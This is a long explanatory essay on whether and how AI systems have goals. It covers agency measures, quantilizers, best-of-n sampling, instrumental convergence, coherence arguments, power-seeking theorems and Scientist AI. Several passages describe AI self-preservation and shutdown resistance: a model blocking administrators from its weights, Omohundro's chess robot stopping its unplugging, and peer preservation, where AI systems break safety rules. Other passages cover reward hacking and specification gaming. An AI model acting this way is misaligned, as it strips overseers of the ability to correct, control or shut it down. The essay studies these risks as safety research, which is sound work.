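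Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including the coin-flipper's. We might therefore require a goal for which the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that the systems that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones. A policy that randomises between two actions can't be the only optimal policy, because always taking the better of the two would do at least as well. And for any deterministic policy, we can invent an environment in which a single departure makes success impossible.

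This requirement gives strange results. The left-goer passes because we can attribute to it the belief that one step to the right would ruin everything, and a stopped clock passes for a similar reason. The 80% seeker fails, although it is a much better example of something that wants cheese.

Allowing for limited abilities changes the result. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he takes the first, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home one time in four, and no other policy he could follow without memory does as well. A random policy can therefore be the only optimal one if the theorist also assumes the right limitation.

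The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses these results to question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. It contrasts this with the approach of Orseau and colleagues, who rank interpretations by how well they predict behaviour and how simple they are. The new results show that such a ranking can't come from consistency alone. But McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework can't yet identify which interpretations are better or more natural. They doubt that it would ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does.

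### Choosing goals and changing the world

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial utility function by limiting which parts of the world a goal can be about. If the goal can only be about whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions: preferring to get it, preferring not to, and not caring. A mouse that always goes left then scores 0.

A test can also miss a goal if it limits what the goal can depend on. Suppose cheese is on one side and bread on the other, and someone tells the mover which to fetch, naming each half the time. A perfectly obedient mover gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for pursuing cheese. If the goal can also depend on the instruction, the mover scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Most AI agents get their tasks from instructions, so a test that ignores the instructions could miss most of what the agents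 do.

Changing the environment is a good way to separate goals that normally go together. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations tested, so two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores if they end up in different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest that deliberate changes might distinguish a true goal from something that merely accompanied it during testing. In the grid experiments, for example, such a change revealed that GPT-OSS-20B would collect a useless key.

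Rajcic and Søgaard would also put systems in realistic simulations with other agents, to observe features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms without first deciding what the systems' goals are. They acknowledge that the value of such tests depends on how closely the simulation resembles real life. People may also use AI systems differently in the future.

### Looking inside

If two goals lead to the same behaviour, the difference might still be visible in the mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. Either of two goals could explain her call. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers.

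Now suppose Alice is a computer program. One version reads the cards and calls if her chance of winning is above one half, while the other reads Bob's behaviour and calls if her chance is below one half. Anyone who read the code could tell them apart, provided the variable called "chance of winning" really stood for that. Neural networks have no such labels, so a researcher has to work out what each internal state stands for.

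Researchers have begun to look for goals in models' internal activity. Xu and Rivera applied a classifier to a model's activity, but it did not identify any particular goal. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a map from GPT-OSS-20B's activity, but the map resembles a belief more than a desire.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals exist in this form. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Once they had enough data, the second classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it.

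That conclusion seems too strong for the experiment. The networks were tiny, sorting data points is a very minimal goal, and goals are hard to detect in raw weights because two networks can compute the same thing with their parts in a different order. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the failure, though both linear and non-linear versions failed. Xu and Rivera had more success using internal activity than this experiment had using weights.

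They have a better argument from biology, citing a study of mice in which El-Gaby and colleagues found brain cells that track an animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal is. An animal might therefore reach its goals reliably without any internal state that represents them. A search for a stored goal in such an animal, or in a network that worked the same way, would find nothing.

### Cheese or something yellow

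Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Inspecting its brain might reveal a state that responds to yellow, but we would still have to decide whether to call its goal cheese.

A behavioural test can avoid that decision. A tester puts white cheese on one side and a yellow ball on the other, swaps them at random, and watches the mouse take ten steps. One hypothesis is that the mouse goes toward yellow things 80% of the time, and the other is that it goes toward cheese 80% of the time. Each step toward the ball favours the first hypothesis by four to one, and each step toward the cheese favours the second by the same amount. If the mouse goes toward the ball eight times and the cheese twice, the combined odds are 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096 to one, in favour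 of yellow.

The odds compare only these two hypotheses and don't rule out others, such as that the mouse likes round things, or that it hates yellow but is anti-rational. But anyone who accepts the two hypotheses and the data must accept the odds, whether or not they believe mice really want anything. The result also supports the prediction that the mouse will probably go for a yellow ball next time. Offering it a round blue ball would test whether it likes round things.

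The same approach works for Rajcic and Søgaard's AI safety case, a language model that blocks administrators from accessing its weights. The model might be protecting itself, or it might block any command that looks like an attack. Engineers could send it a harmless-looking command to replace its weights and, separately, an apparent attack on an unrelated system. If it blocked only the first, that would fit the self-protection hypothesis much better, and the engineers could better predict which commands it would block next.

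## Would an AI with no rationality be harmless?

If engineers know that a machine draws every output at random, they know it has no goals and don't need to test for them. Such a machine also wouldn't gather resources to pursue a goal, as many goal-directed agents would according to the claim of instrumental convergence. The main argument for ignoring it is that serious harm usually takes many correct steps, which random outputs would almost never produce.

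### Fifty characters

Suppose some harm requires one particular message of 50 characters, such as an instruction to a bank. A program draws each character with equal probability from the 26 letters and a space. Each character is right one time in 27, so the chance that the whole message is right is

$$\left(\frac{1}{27}\right)^{50} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-72}$$

or about 3 in 10<sup>72</sup>. If a billion such programs had each printed a billion messages a second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them had printed this one would still be only about 1 in 10<sup>36</sup>.

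Many different messages might do the same harm, but even if 10<sup>50</sup> of the possible messages were harmful, each attempt would have only about a 3 in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of producing one.

The argument from improbability is sound for long messages, but a short message can also do harm, depending on what the program is connected to. Suppose a computer erases its disk whenever "wipe" appears in its input. A random program prints 531,441 characters on average before it produces that word, which takes about 15 hours at ten characters a second.

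### Four commands

A random controller with only a few commands can be much more dangerous than one that has to spell out its instructions. Suppose it has four, one of which opens a valve that should stay shut, and it picks one at random at each step. It avoids the valve with probability 3/4 each time, so the chance that it opens the valve at least once in ten steps is

$$1 - \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 0.94$$

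A competent operator who knew about the valve would never open it. Here the controller is dangerous because it lacks rationality.

Engineers can reduce the danger by making the valve open only after several commands in a fixed order, with no others in between. The table assumes that sequences of two to four commands contain no repeats.

| Commands needed in a row | Chance of opening the valve within ten steps |
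|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 2.7% |
| 10 | About one in a million |

Even a ten-command code protects only temporarily if nobody switches the controller off. A random controller issuing one command per second would typically produce the code within a couple of weeks.

A Japanese YouTuber known as Mutekimaru accidentally ran a version of this experiment with pet fish. According to PC Gamer's *YouTuber's pet fish commit credit card fraud on stream*, a camera tracked the fish as they swam over a grid of Nintendo Switch buttons, and software sent the matching inputs to the console. One day the game crashed while Mutekimaru was away, and the fish began controlling the main menu. SoraNews24's *Pokemon playing fish commit credit card fraud against owner in Japan* (2023) reports that they reached Nintendo's online shop, where a saved password let them log in with a single button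 press. The owner's credit card details were also saved, and the fish added 500 yen (about $3.90) to his account, though any goals they may have had were unrelated to the shop.

The same channel's fish had finished *Pokémon Sapphire* in 2020 after about 3,195 hours, compared with the 30 hours PC Gamer's writer claimed to need. Finishing the game takes many correct moves, but a player keeps most of the progress made before a mistake, so the fish didn't need to make all those moves in a row.

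### When people believe the output

A machine connected only to a screen can still do harm if people act on what it displays. The program that prints three random characters is fairly safe in this respect, since it prints gibberish nearly every time and nobody would consult it for long. But if a program printed only "safe" or "unsafe", chosen at random, its answers would always look sensible, and it would call a failing dam safe half the time.

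The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm misplaced trust in software can do. Errors in Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches, made money appear to be missing. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches liable for these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. Horizon's output was faulty rather than random, and presumably many of its figures were right, which would have made the wrong ones easier to believe.

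In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office Horizon Inquiry, attributed the suffering to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy. He described bankruptcies, lost homes, broken marriages and long prison sentences, and said he had heard of people driven to take their own lives. By early June 2025, the largest compensation scheme had received 9,887 eligible claims. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000.

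Horizon had no goal and could not prosecute anyone. People brought the prosecutions, and some of them had reason to doubt Horizon's figures. According to the BBC, the inquiry found that senior and less senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. The Post Office still falsely presented Horizon's data as accurate.

A purely random program could cause the same kind of harm if people trusted it. Suppose that every month it picks 10 out of 10,000 branches at random and reports that money is missing from them. It would make 120 accusations a year, none based on evidence, although a few might happen to be true.

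### A million tries

Chance also becomes more effective when something selects among its results. Suppose one random proposal in a million works, and a reliable filter recognises it. A million independent tries all fail with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10^6}\right)^{10^6} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

so the filter finds at least one working proposal about 63% of the time. With three million tries, the figure is 95%. A computer that tested a thousand proposals a second would get through the first million in about 17 minutes.

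A lock with a six-digit code is one such filter. It opens for only one of a million possible codes. Someone guessing at random would have a 63% chance of opening it within a million guesses, unless the lock limited the number of attempts.

Most filters are less reliable than a lock. If a filter wrongly accepted one bad proposal in ten thousand, a million tries would yield about a hundred bad proposals for each good one, and someone would have to recheck them all.

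Selecting only complete successes would not help with the 50-character message, because a random program would need around 10<sup>71</sup> tries. If a filter instead kept every correct character and the program redrew only the others, the program would complete the message after about 120 rounds on average. But this filter must encode which characters are correct, so the information in the message comes from the filter, not from the random draws.

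Evolution accumulates partial successes without anyone knowing the result in advance. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, but those that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common, and later mutations build on them. Over many generations this produces eyes and wings, which would be extremely improbable as the result of a single random draw.

Engineers use the same method when they vary designs at random and keep the ones with the best scores. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk. They reached high speeds by growing large legs and falling over. The mutations were random, but selection for speed favoured this result, and the score did not require the creatures to stay upright.

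### Best-of-*n* sampling

Developers can apply selection to language models through best-of-*n* sampling. The model writes *n* answers to a question, a scoring program rates each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time and a program can check the solution, 50 independent attempts will include a correct one about 92% of the time.

An answer can win only if the model produces it in at least one of the *n* attempts, so best-of-*n* sampling can make any given answer at most *n* times as likely as before. The average change is smaller. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a known upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the chosen answer:

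$$D_{KL} \leq \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

When *n* is 100, the limit is about 3.6, so the chosen answer is at most about 37 times as likely as before, as a geometric average.

This form of selection can do no better than its scoring program. If the program overrates some bad answers, drawing more answers creates more chances to pick one of them. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softened version that sometimes picks an answer with a lower score. According to its mathematical bound, ordinary best-of-*n* sampling is better when the scores are perfect, but some softening is better when they are not.

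### Which part is rational?

Selection can give a system a goal that its random part lacks. Suppose the coin-flipper from the cheese world only proposes steps, and a filter that can see the cheese rejects any step away from it. If the coin-flipper may make up to *n* proposals before the mover has to accept the last one, the mover gets the cheese with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

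With two proposals, the mover succeeds 75% of the time, and with seven it succeeds more than 99% of the time. On MEG, MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the mover with two proposals scores about 0.13 for pursuing cheese, and the coin-flipper scores 0.

If we judge rationality by behaviour, it belongs to the whole system. The filter makes the steps depend on where the cheese is, but it can choose only among the steps proposed to it. If the left-goer proposed the steps instead, they would all be to the left, and the mover would get the cheese only half the time.

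When a person selects from a generator's outputs, it seems more natural to call the person rational and the generator a tool. A chemist who tests random mixtures until one explodes has a goal, even though the mixing machine does not. Someone who examined only the machine would correctly conclude that it had no goals but could still miss the danger, whether a person or a program did the selecting.

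Even before any selection, a language model produces much better answers than a random generator. A capable model that fails erratically still gives the filter many good answers to choose from, so finding one takes far fewer tries.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed using chance to make a capable AI system safer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only the money, a system that maximises expected utility has no reason to avoid causing a crash. When a utility function is incomplete, the plan that scores highest may do so because of something the function leaves out.

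Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any optimisation. The base might describe what a human trader would do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base's probability, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. An engineer could approximate a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 actions from the base and picking one of the ten best at random, whereas best-of-1,000 sampling would always take the best one.

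If *D*(*a*) is the base's probability of action *a*, the quantilizer's probability is

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action on the boundary receives whatever probability is left over. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of *q* in the base, so dividing by *q* makes their probabilities add up to 1 and makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was.

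Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that the utility function leaves out, as long as it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The last sum is the base's expected cost, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that. The designers don't need to know the cost, because the inequality holds for every possible *c*.

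Suppose a human trader's most profitable plan would cause a crash costing other people $1 billion, and the trader picks that plan one time in a million.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of a crash | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the trader) | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.000001 (always picks the most profitable plan) | 1 | $1 billion |

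A quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any method with the same guarantee. To keep the cost within 1/*q* times the base's for every possible *c*, a method must keep each action's probability within 1/*q* times the base's. A quantilizer gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows. Best-of-100 sampling also makes no action more than 100 times as likely, but its choice lies on average at about the top 1% of the base, compared with the top 0.5% for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

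Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. One was a pinball game in which a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, systems trained to maximise the given score exploited it and did badly at what the designer wanted, while quantilizers did better. Compared with imitating the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley.

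### A dangerous base

The guarantee limits a quantilizer's expected harm only relative to that of the base. The random controller with four commands opens the valve a quarter of the time. If it is the base and *q* = 1/4, the bound allows the quantilizer to open the valve four times as often, which is every time. The quantilizer will do so if opening the valve has the highest expected utility.

A random base also works badly for long plans, even if it is harmless. Useful plans are so rare among random ones that *q* would have to be tiny to exclude the useless ones, and 1/*q* would then be too large for the guarantee to offer much protection.

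*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related problem, in which the reward an agent observes is false in some states. The agent explores at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those with high observed rewards and stays there. Suppose 100 states have high enough observed rewards and ten of them are corrupt. The agent ends up in a corrupt state 10% of the time, whereas one that went straight to the highest observed reward might do so every time. But if as many as 100 states in the whole world are corrupt, they could include all 100 that the agent picks from, so choosing at random would not guarantee any protection.

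Human behaviour seems a safer base, but ordinary actions can have large hidden effects. Suppose half of a person's usual actions bring a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. These cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 might pick only from the harmful half and do 100 of harm every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, quantilizers lose their guarantee and only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether any important real task meets the conditions in which quantilizers do best.

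MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular moves in a row, and the base makes each of them one time in ten. The base causes the disaster once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses among whole sequences of ten moves would cause it at most once in a billion attempts. If it chose each move separately and ranked the dangerous move highest every time, it would certainly cause the disaster.

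Another difficulty is that the base may be only a model of how people behave. Suppose a person would never take a certain harmful action, but a model trained to predict that person gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 could then take the action one time in ten.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar problem in the training of language models. During reinforcement learning, developers penalise a model for moving too far from a base model that only predicts text. The paper proves that when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted agent's actions, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced system. The systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment in fine-tuning a language model suggested that the result could matter in practice.

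## Which arguments about AI danger depend on goal-directedness?

Taylor designed quantilizers for systems that choose actions by their consequences, because such a system may cause harm in pursuing a harmless goal. The best-known reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means.

### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that intelligent systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless people design them with care. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) develops the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win more games if a roboticist unplugs it, so if it is rational, it would try to prevent that. If it expected the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it would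 have a reason to stop him permanently. It would also have reasons to break into computers for processing power and to rob banks to pay for chess tutors, because its utility function counts nothing except chess.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file their tax returns, but they file them because not filing would get in the way of almost everything else they want. Bostrom argues that some means raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, which gives many intelligent agents a reason to pursue them and makes it likely that they will. He lists self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

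We can see what the argument requires by comparing the robot with a machine that picks legal chess moves at random.

| Premise | Is it true of the random machine? |
|---|---|
| Staying switched on leads to more wins | Yes, since it wins an occasional game by luck |
| The system has a goal that extends into the future | No |
| The system can work out which actions would keep it on | No |
| The system chooses actions for what they lead to | No |
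| Harmful ways of staying on are available to it | Perhaps, depending on its connections |
| Nothing in its goal counts against using them | Yes, but only because it has no goal |

Both machines win more chess games if they stay switched on. This affects only the robot's behaviour, because only the robot chooses actions for their results.

An ordinary chess program chooses moves for their results, but nobody worries that it will rob a bank. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) bases an objection on this. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its designers defined, so the program cannot pursue that goal outside the game. This objection is good if the search space contains only chess moves. It is weaker for an AI agent that types commands on a computer, because the argument about danger applies to whatever actions a system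 compares, and this agent's possible actions include copying files and stopping other programs.

A modest goal does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32, because each check slightly raises the probability of success. This assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and loses nothing it cares about by checking. A system that stopped when it was fairly sure would not behave this way.

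The idea that a means helps an agent achieve a goal is also somewhat vague. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Suppose the chess robot spends its last $1,000 on a backup battery. It is more likely to win than if it had burned the money, but perhaps less likely than if it had hired a tutor. An agent that chooses by consequences needs a reason to prefer the battery to everything else it could do, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't guarantee one in any particular case.

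### Driving from Memphis to Memphis

Instrumental convergence applies to systems that pursue goals fairly consistently. Omohundro also offers a reason to expect advanced AI systems to become like that, known as the coherence argument. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person would pay $10 for each move to a city they prefer, they could drive in circles forever, spending $30 on each loop and ending up where they began.

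Inconsistent beliefs can be costly too. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance should accept two $6 bets, one paying $10 if it rains and the other paying $10 if it doesn't. They pay $12 and get back $10 whether or not it rains.

According to Omohundro, the expected utility theorem shows that an agent is vulnerable to such losses unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. In markets, competitors profit from other people's inconsistencies, and in evolution, species that behave irrationally lose out to others. These pressures remove only the weaknesses that others are currently exploiting. Omohundro thinks an AI system that could examine and rewrite its own program would also remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet.

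He adds that the repairs must not take too many resources, and Bostrom considers this condition a serious limitation. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. Even an agent with goals may therefore have no strong reason to become perfectly consistent.

### Objections to the coherence argument

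In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) makes the more basic objection that coherence arguments concern agents that already have preferences, and don't show that an intelligent system must have any. A system can act in a certain way simply because somebody programmed it to. This seems right, because Omohundro defines exploitation as losing resources without any compensating benefit according to one's own values. The left-goer in the cheese world might hand over all its money if somebody wired it to, but it would not be worse off by its own values, because it has none. The trivial utility function, which fits any behaviour after the fact, doesn't help coherence arguments either, since a system that maximises it need not seek power or resources.

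In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to another assumption, that a rational agent can compare any two options. Suppose a woman has no preference between a job as a lawyer and a job as a musician, and still has none if the law job pays $100 a year less. She has a gap in her preferences rather than indifference, because if she were indifferent between the jobs, the $100 cut would make her prefer the music job.

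This gap seems to leave her open to exploitation. She might swap the law job for the music job, then swap the music job for the law job at lower pay, which she considers worse than what she started with. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the better-paid law job, she refuses the worse-paid one. She avoids the loss even though no single utility function represents her preferences.

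One possible reply is that her rule makes her more consistent over time. Once she has given up the better law job, she acts as though she preferred music to the worse law job. After many such choices, she might be hard to distinguish from someone whose preferences had no gaps. How consistent she becomes depends on which options she happens to meet, so the reply weakens Thornley's objection but doesn't remove it.

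Adam Bales, also a philosopher, examines the same argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and concludes that it fails. We may expect advanced AI systems to avoid exploitation, but it does not follow that they will act as though they maximised expected utility.

None of these objections shows that advanced AI systems will lack goals. Shah himself thinks it quite likely that they will be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. Some tasks also seem to need goal-directed systems. Nobody can list the steps to a cure for cancer, so people have to describe that task by its outcome, and a system that succeeded would probably have to choose its steps based on their likely results.

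Shah concludes that goal-directedness is a design choice, and that researchers should look for alternatives that are nearly as efficient. For example, a system might take instructions in ordinary language and have enough common sense not to stop people from changing them. Wei Dai, a researcher who replied to Shah online, is about equally pessimistic about both approaches. He thinks competition might push the alternatives toward goal-directed designs. Shah answers that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, though he grants that developers might underestimate that chance or feel forced to race.

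### One outcome or three

If coherence arguments don't show that AI systems will be perfectly rational, it matters how much rationality instrumental convergence requires. Suppose an agent can make one of two moves. The first leads to a single final outcome, and the second lets it choose among three others. If the agent's reward for each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. A perfectly rational agent therefore takes the second move three quarters of the time, even though it doesn't value having options for their own sake.

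| Chooser | How often it takes the second move |
|---|---|
| Always heads for the best outcome | 75% |
| Finds the right move 80% of the time | 65% |
| Finds the right move 51% of the time | 50.5% |
| Tosses a coin between the two moves | 50% |
| Picks one of the four outcomes at random and goes there | 75% |
| Always heads for the worst outcome | 75% |

The coin-flipper takes the second move half the time, whatever the rewards are. A chooser that does better than chance favors the second move, but only slightly if it is only slightly better than chance. The chooser that heads for the worst outcome, like the avoider in the cheese world, favors the second move as much as the perfect chooser does, because the worst outcome is also among the three that the second move can reach in three cases out of four.

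The chooser that picks an outcome at random also has no preferences, yet it takes the second move as often as the perfect chooser. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) discusses such a chooser and compares it to someone who drives to a random destination, which is quite different from turning the steering wheel at random. The driver picks a destination for no reason but needs skill to get there, whereas a system that picks every action at random has no such skill.

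### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result that does not require optimal choice. They consider any procedure that takes a setting *θ*, such as a reward function, and gives each set of outcomes a probability. Let *A* be a smaller set of outcomes and *B* a larger one. The procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if swapping rewards between outcomes can turn every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. If there are *n* such swaps, and they always produce different allowed settings, then

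$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\geq\; n \times \#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') < p(A \mid \theta')\}$$

where # counts the members of a set and *θ'* ranges over all the ways of rearranging the same rewards among the outcomes.

In the example with four outcomes, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards. The single outcome gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the other three gets it in 18, so *n* is 3. This holds for both the perfect chooser and the one that finds the right move 51% of the time, because the inequality depends only on which set is more probable, not by how much. The coin-flipper also satisfies the inequality, but only because it never favours either set, so both counts are zero. The theorem therefore applies to systems with very little rationality, but only a competent system can have a strong tendency.

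In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. An agent that picks its first action at random dies four times in five. But under most reward functions that depend on what happens later, the best policy starts by climbing down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli say that this tendency to stay alive requires an agent that people can retarget between later outcomes, not just between immediate actions.

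Ability matters for a similar reason. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so no change to the rewards can make it pursue something in another room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and is probably retargetable in this sense. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that work for many tasks. They wrote in 2022 that agents trained by reinforcement learning were not dangerous in this way because they could not learn such complex sequences of actions. That is less reassuring now that AI agents complete tasks that take people hours.

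The theorem is about how many settings favour the larger set, not which settings developers will choose or which goals training will produce. Turner and Tadepalli accept that the theorem gives no cause for concern about an AI system whose goals match people's interests, or one that nobody can retarget.

### Instrumental divergence

The agent in the small example favours the second move partly because of how the outcomes are described. If the three outcomes differed only in the colour of a wall, and the agent didn't care about colours, their rewards would be identical and the agent would take the second move only half the time. The result also depends on the agent being able to choose among the three outcomes later. If a die roll determined the outcome instead, an agent that chose perfectly would compare the average reward of the three with the reward for the single outcome. With rewards spread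 evenly between 0 and 1, it would again take the second move half the time.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a broader challenge in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper he published as *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what we could predict about her choices if we knew nothing about her desires. Treating her desires as randomly selected, he finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that leave more choices open later and, as Bostrom expected, choices that preserve her present desires. But he finds no general bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that his results give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

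Gallow also finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and the rewards of all four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. She prefers the coin toss only 29% of the time, and each certain outcome 35% of the time, because the coin toss is worth the average of two rewards, which is less likely to be very high than a single reward. Taking power from people who might fight back would leave much to chance, so this bias could sometimes make Sia less likely to try.

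A defender of Bostrom could reply that nobody will give an AI system goals at random. People will want systems that cure diseases or run companies, and money and computing power help with both. That reply is plausible, but it depends on what those particular goals require, and no longer on the claim that almost any goal would give a system reason to seek money and computing power.

### A predictor without goals

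Training might also give a system human-like goals without any reasoning about means and ends. A model that imitates human writing may resist shutdown because people in its training data try to stay alive, even if surviving doesn't help it do its task. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests this explanation for peer preservation, in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Peer preservation doesn't seem like a rational way to achieve the user's goal, so someone relying on the instrumental convergence argument would not have predicted it.

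Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to avoid both problems with a design they call Scientist AI. They argue that an AI system poses a danger of escaping human control only if it has intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would have the intelligence to understand the world but no goals, and it could act only by answering questions.

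Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that learns the probability that a photograph shows a cat does not meet this definition, but it would if it artificially gave cats twice the weight of dogs. A language model trained only to predict text also has no goals in this sense, though developers usually add them through later training.

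Scientist AI combines a world model, which produces theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which averages the theories' predictions and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. If two theories have equal weight, and one implies that a new drug is lethal while the other implies that it is harmless, the system should report a 50% chance of death. A system that had settled on one theory might report 0%. The preference for simplicity should also make a theory less probable if it includes instructions for pursuing a hidden goal. Ten extra bits of such instructions would make it 1,024 times less probable before the data are considered.

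The design treats text as evidence about its authors. If someone has written "I must survive", the system records that someone wrote those words and then looks for an explanation of why they wrote them. A model trained to continue the text would instead learn to write such sentences itself.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Training would use a fixed set of data and never reward a prediction for what happened after somebody read it. A predictor could then cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If that required 40 particular errors, each with an independent probability of one half, the probability of all 40 would be about one in a trillion, and nothing in training would favour that combination.

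This resembles the argument that a random program will almost never print a harmful message of 50 characters, and has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues limit the result to harms that require many coordinated errors, so it does not cover harms a single wrong answer could cause. The proof also depends on assumptions about training. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but does not give a finished method for it. The case for Scientist AI is therefore still mostly theoretical.

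### From prediction to action

A predictor with no goals can become part of a system that has one. Suppose such a predictor observes the cheese world and correctly predicts what each step would lead to. A few lines of code could query it for the chance of getting the cheese after a step left and after a step right, then take the step with the higher chance. The resulting system would behave exactly like the perfect seeker.

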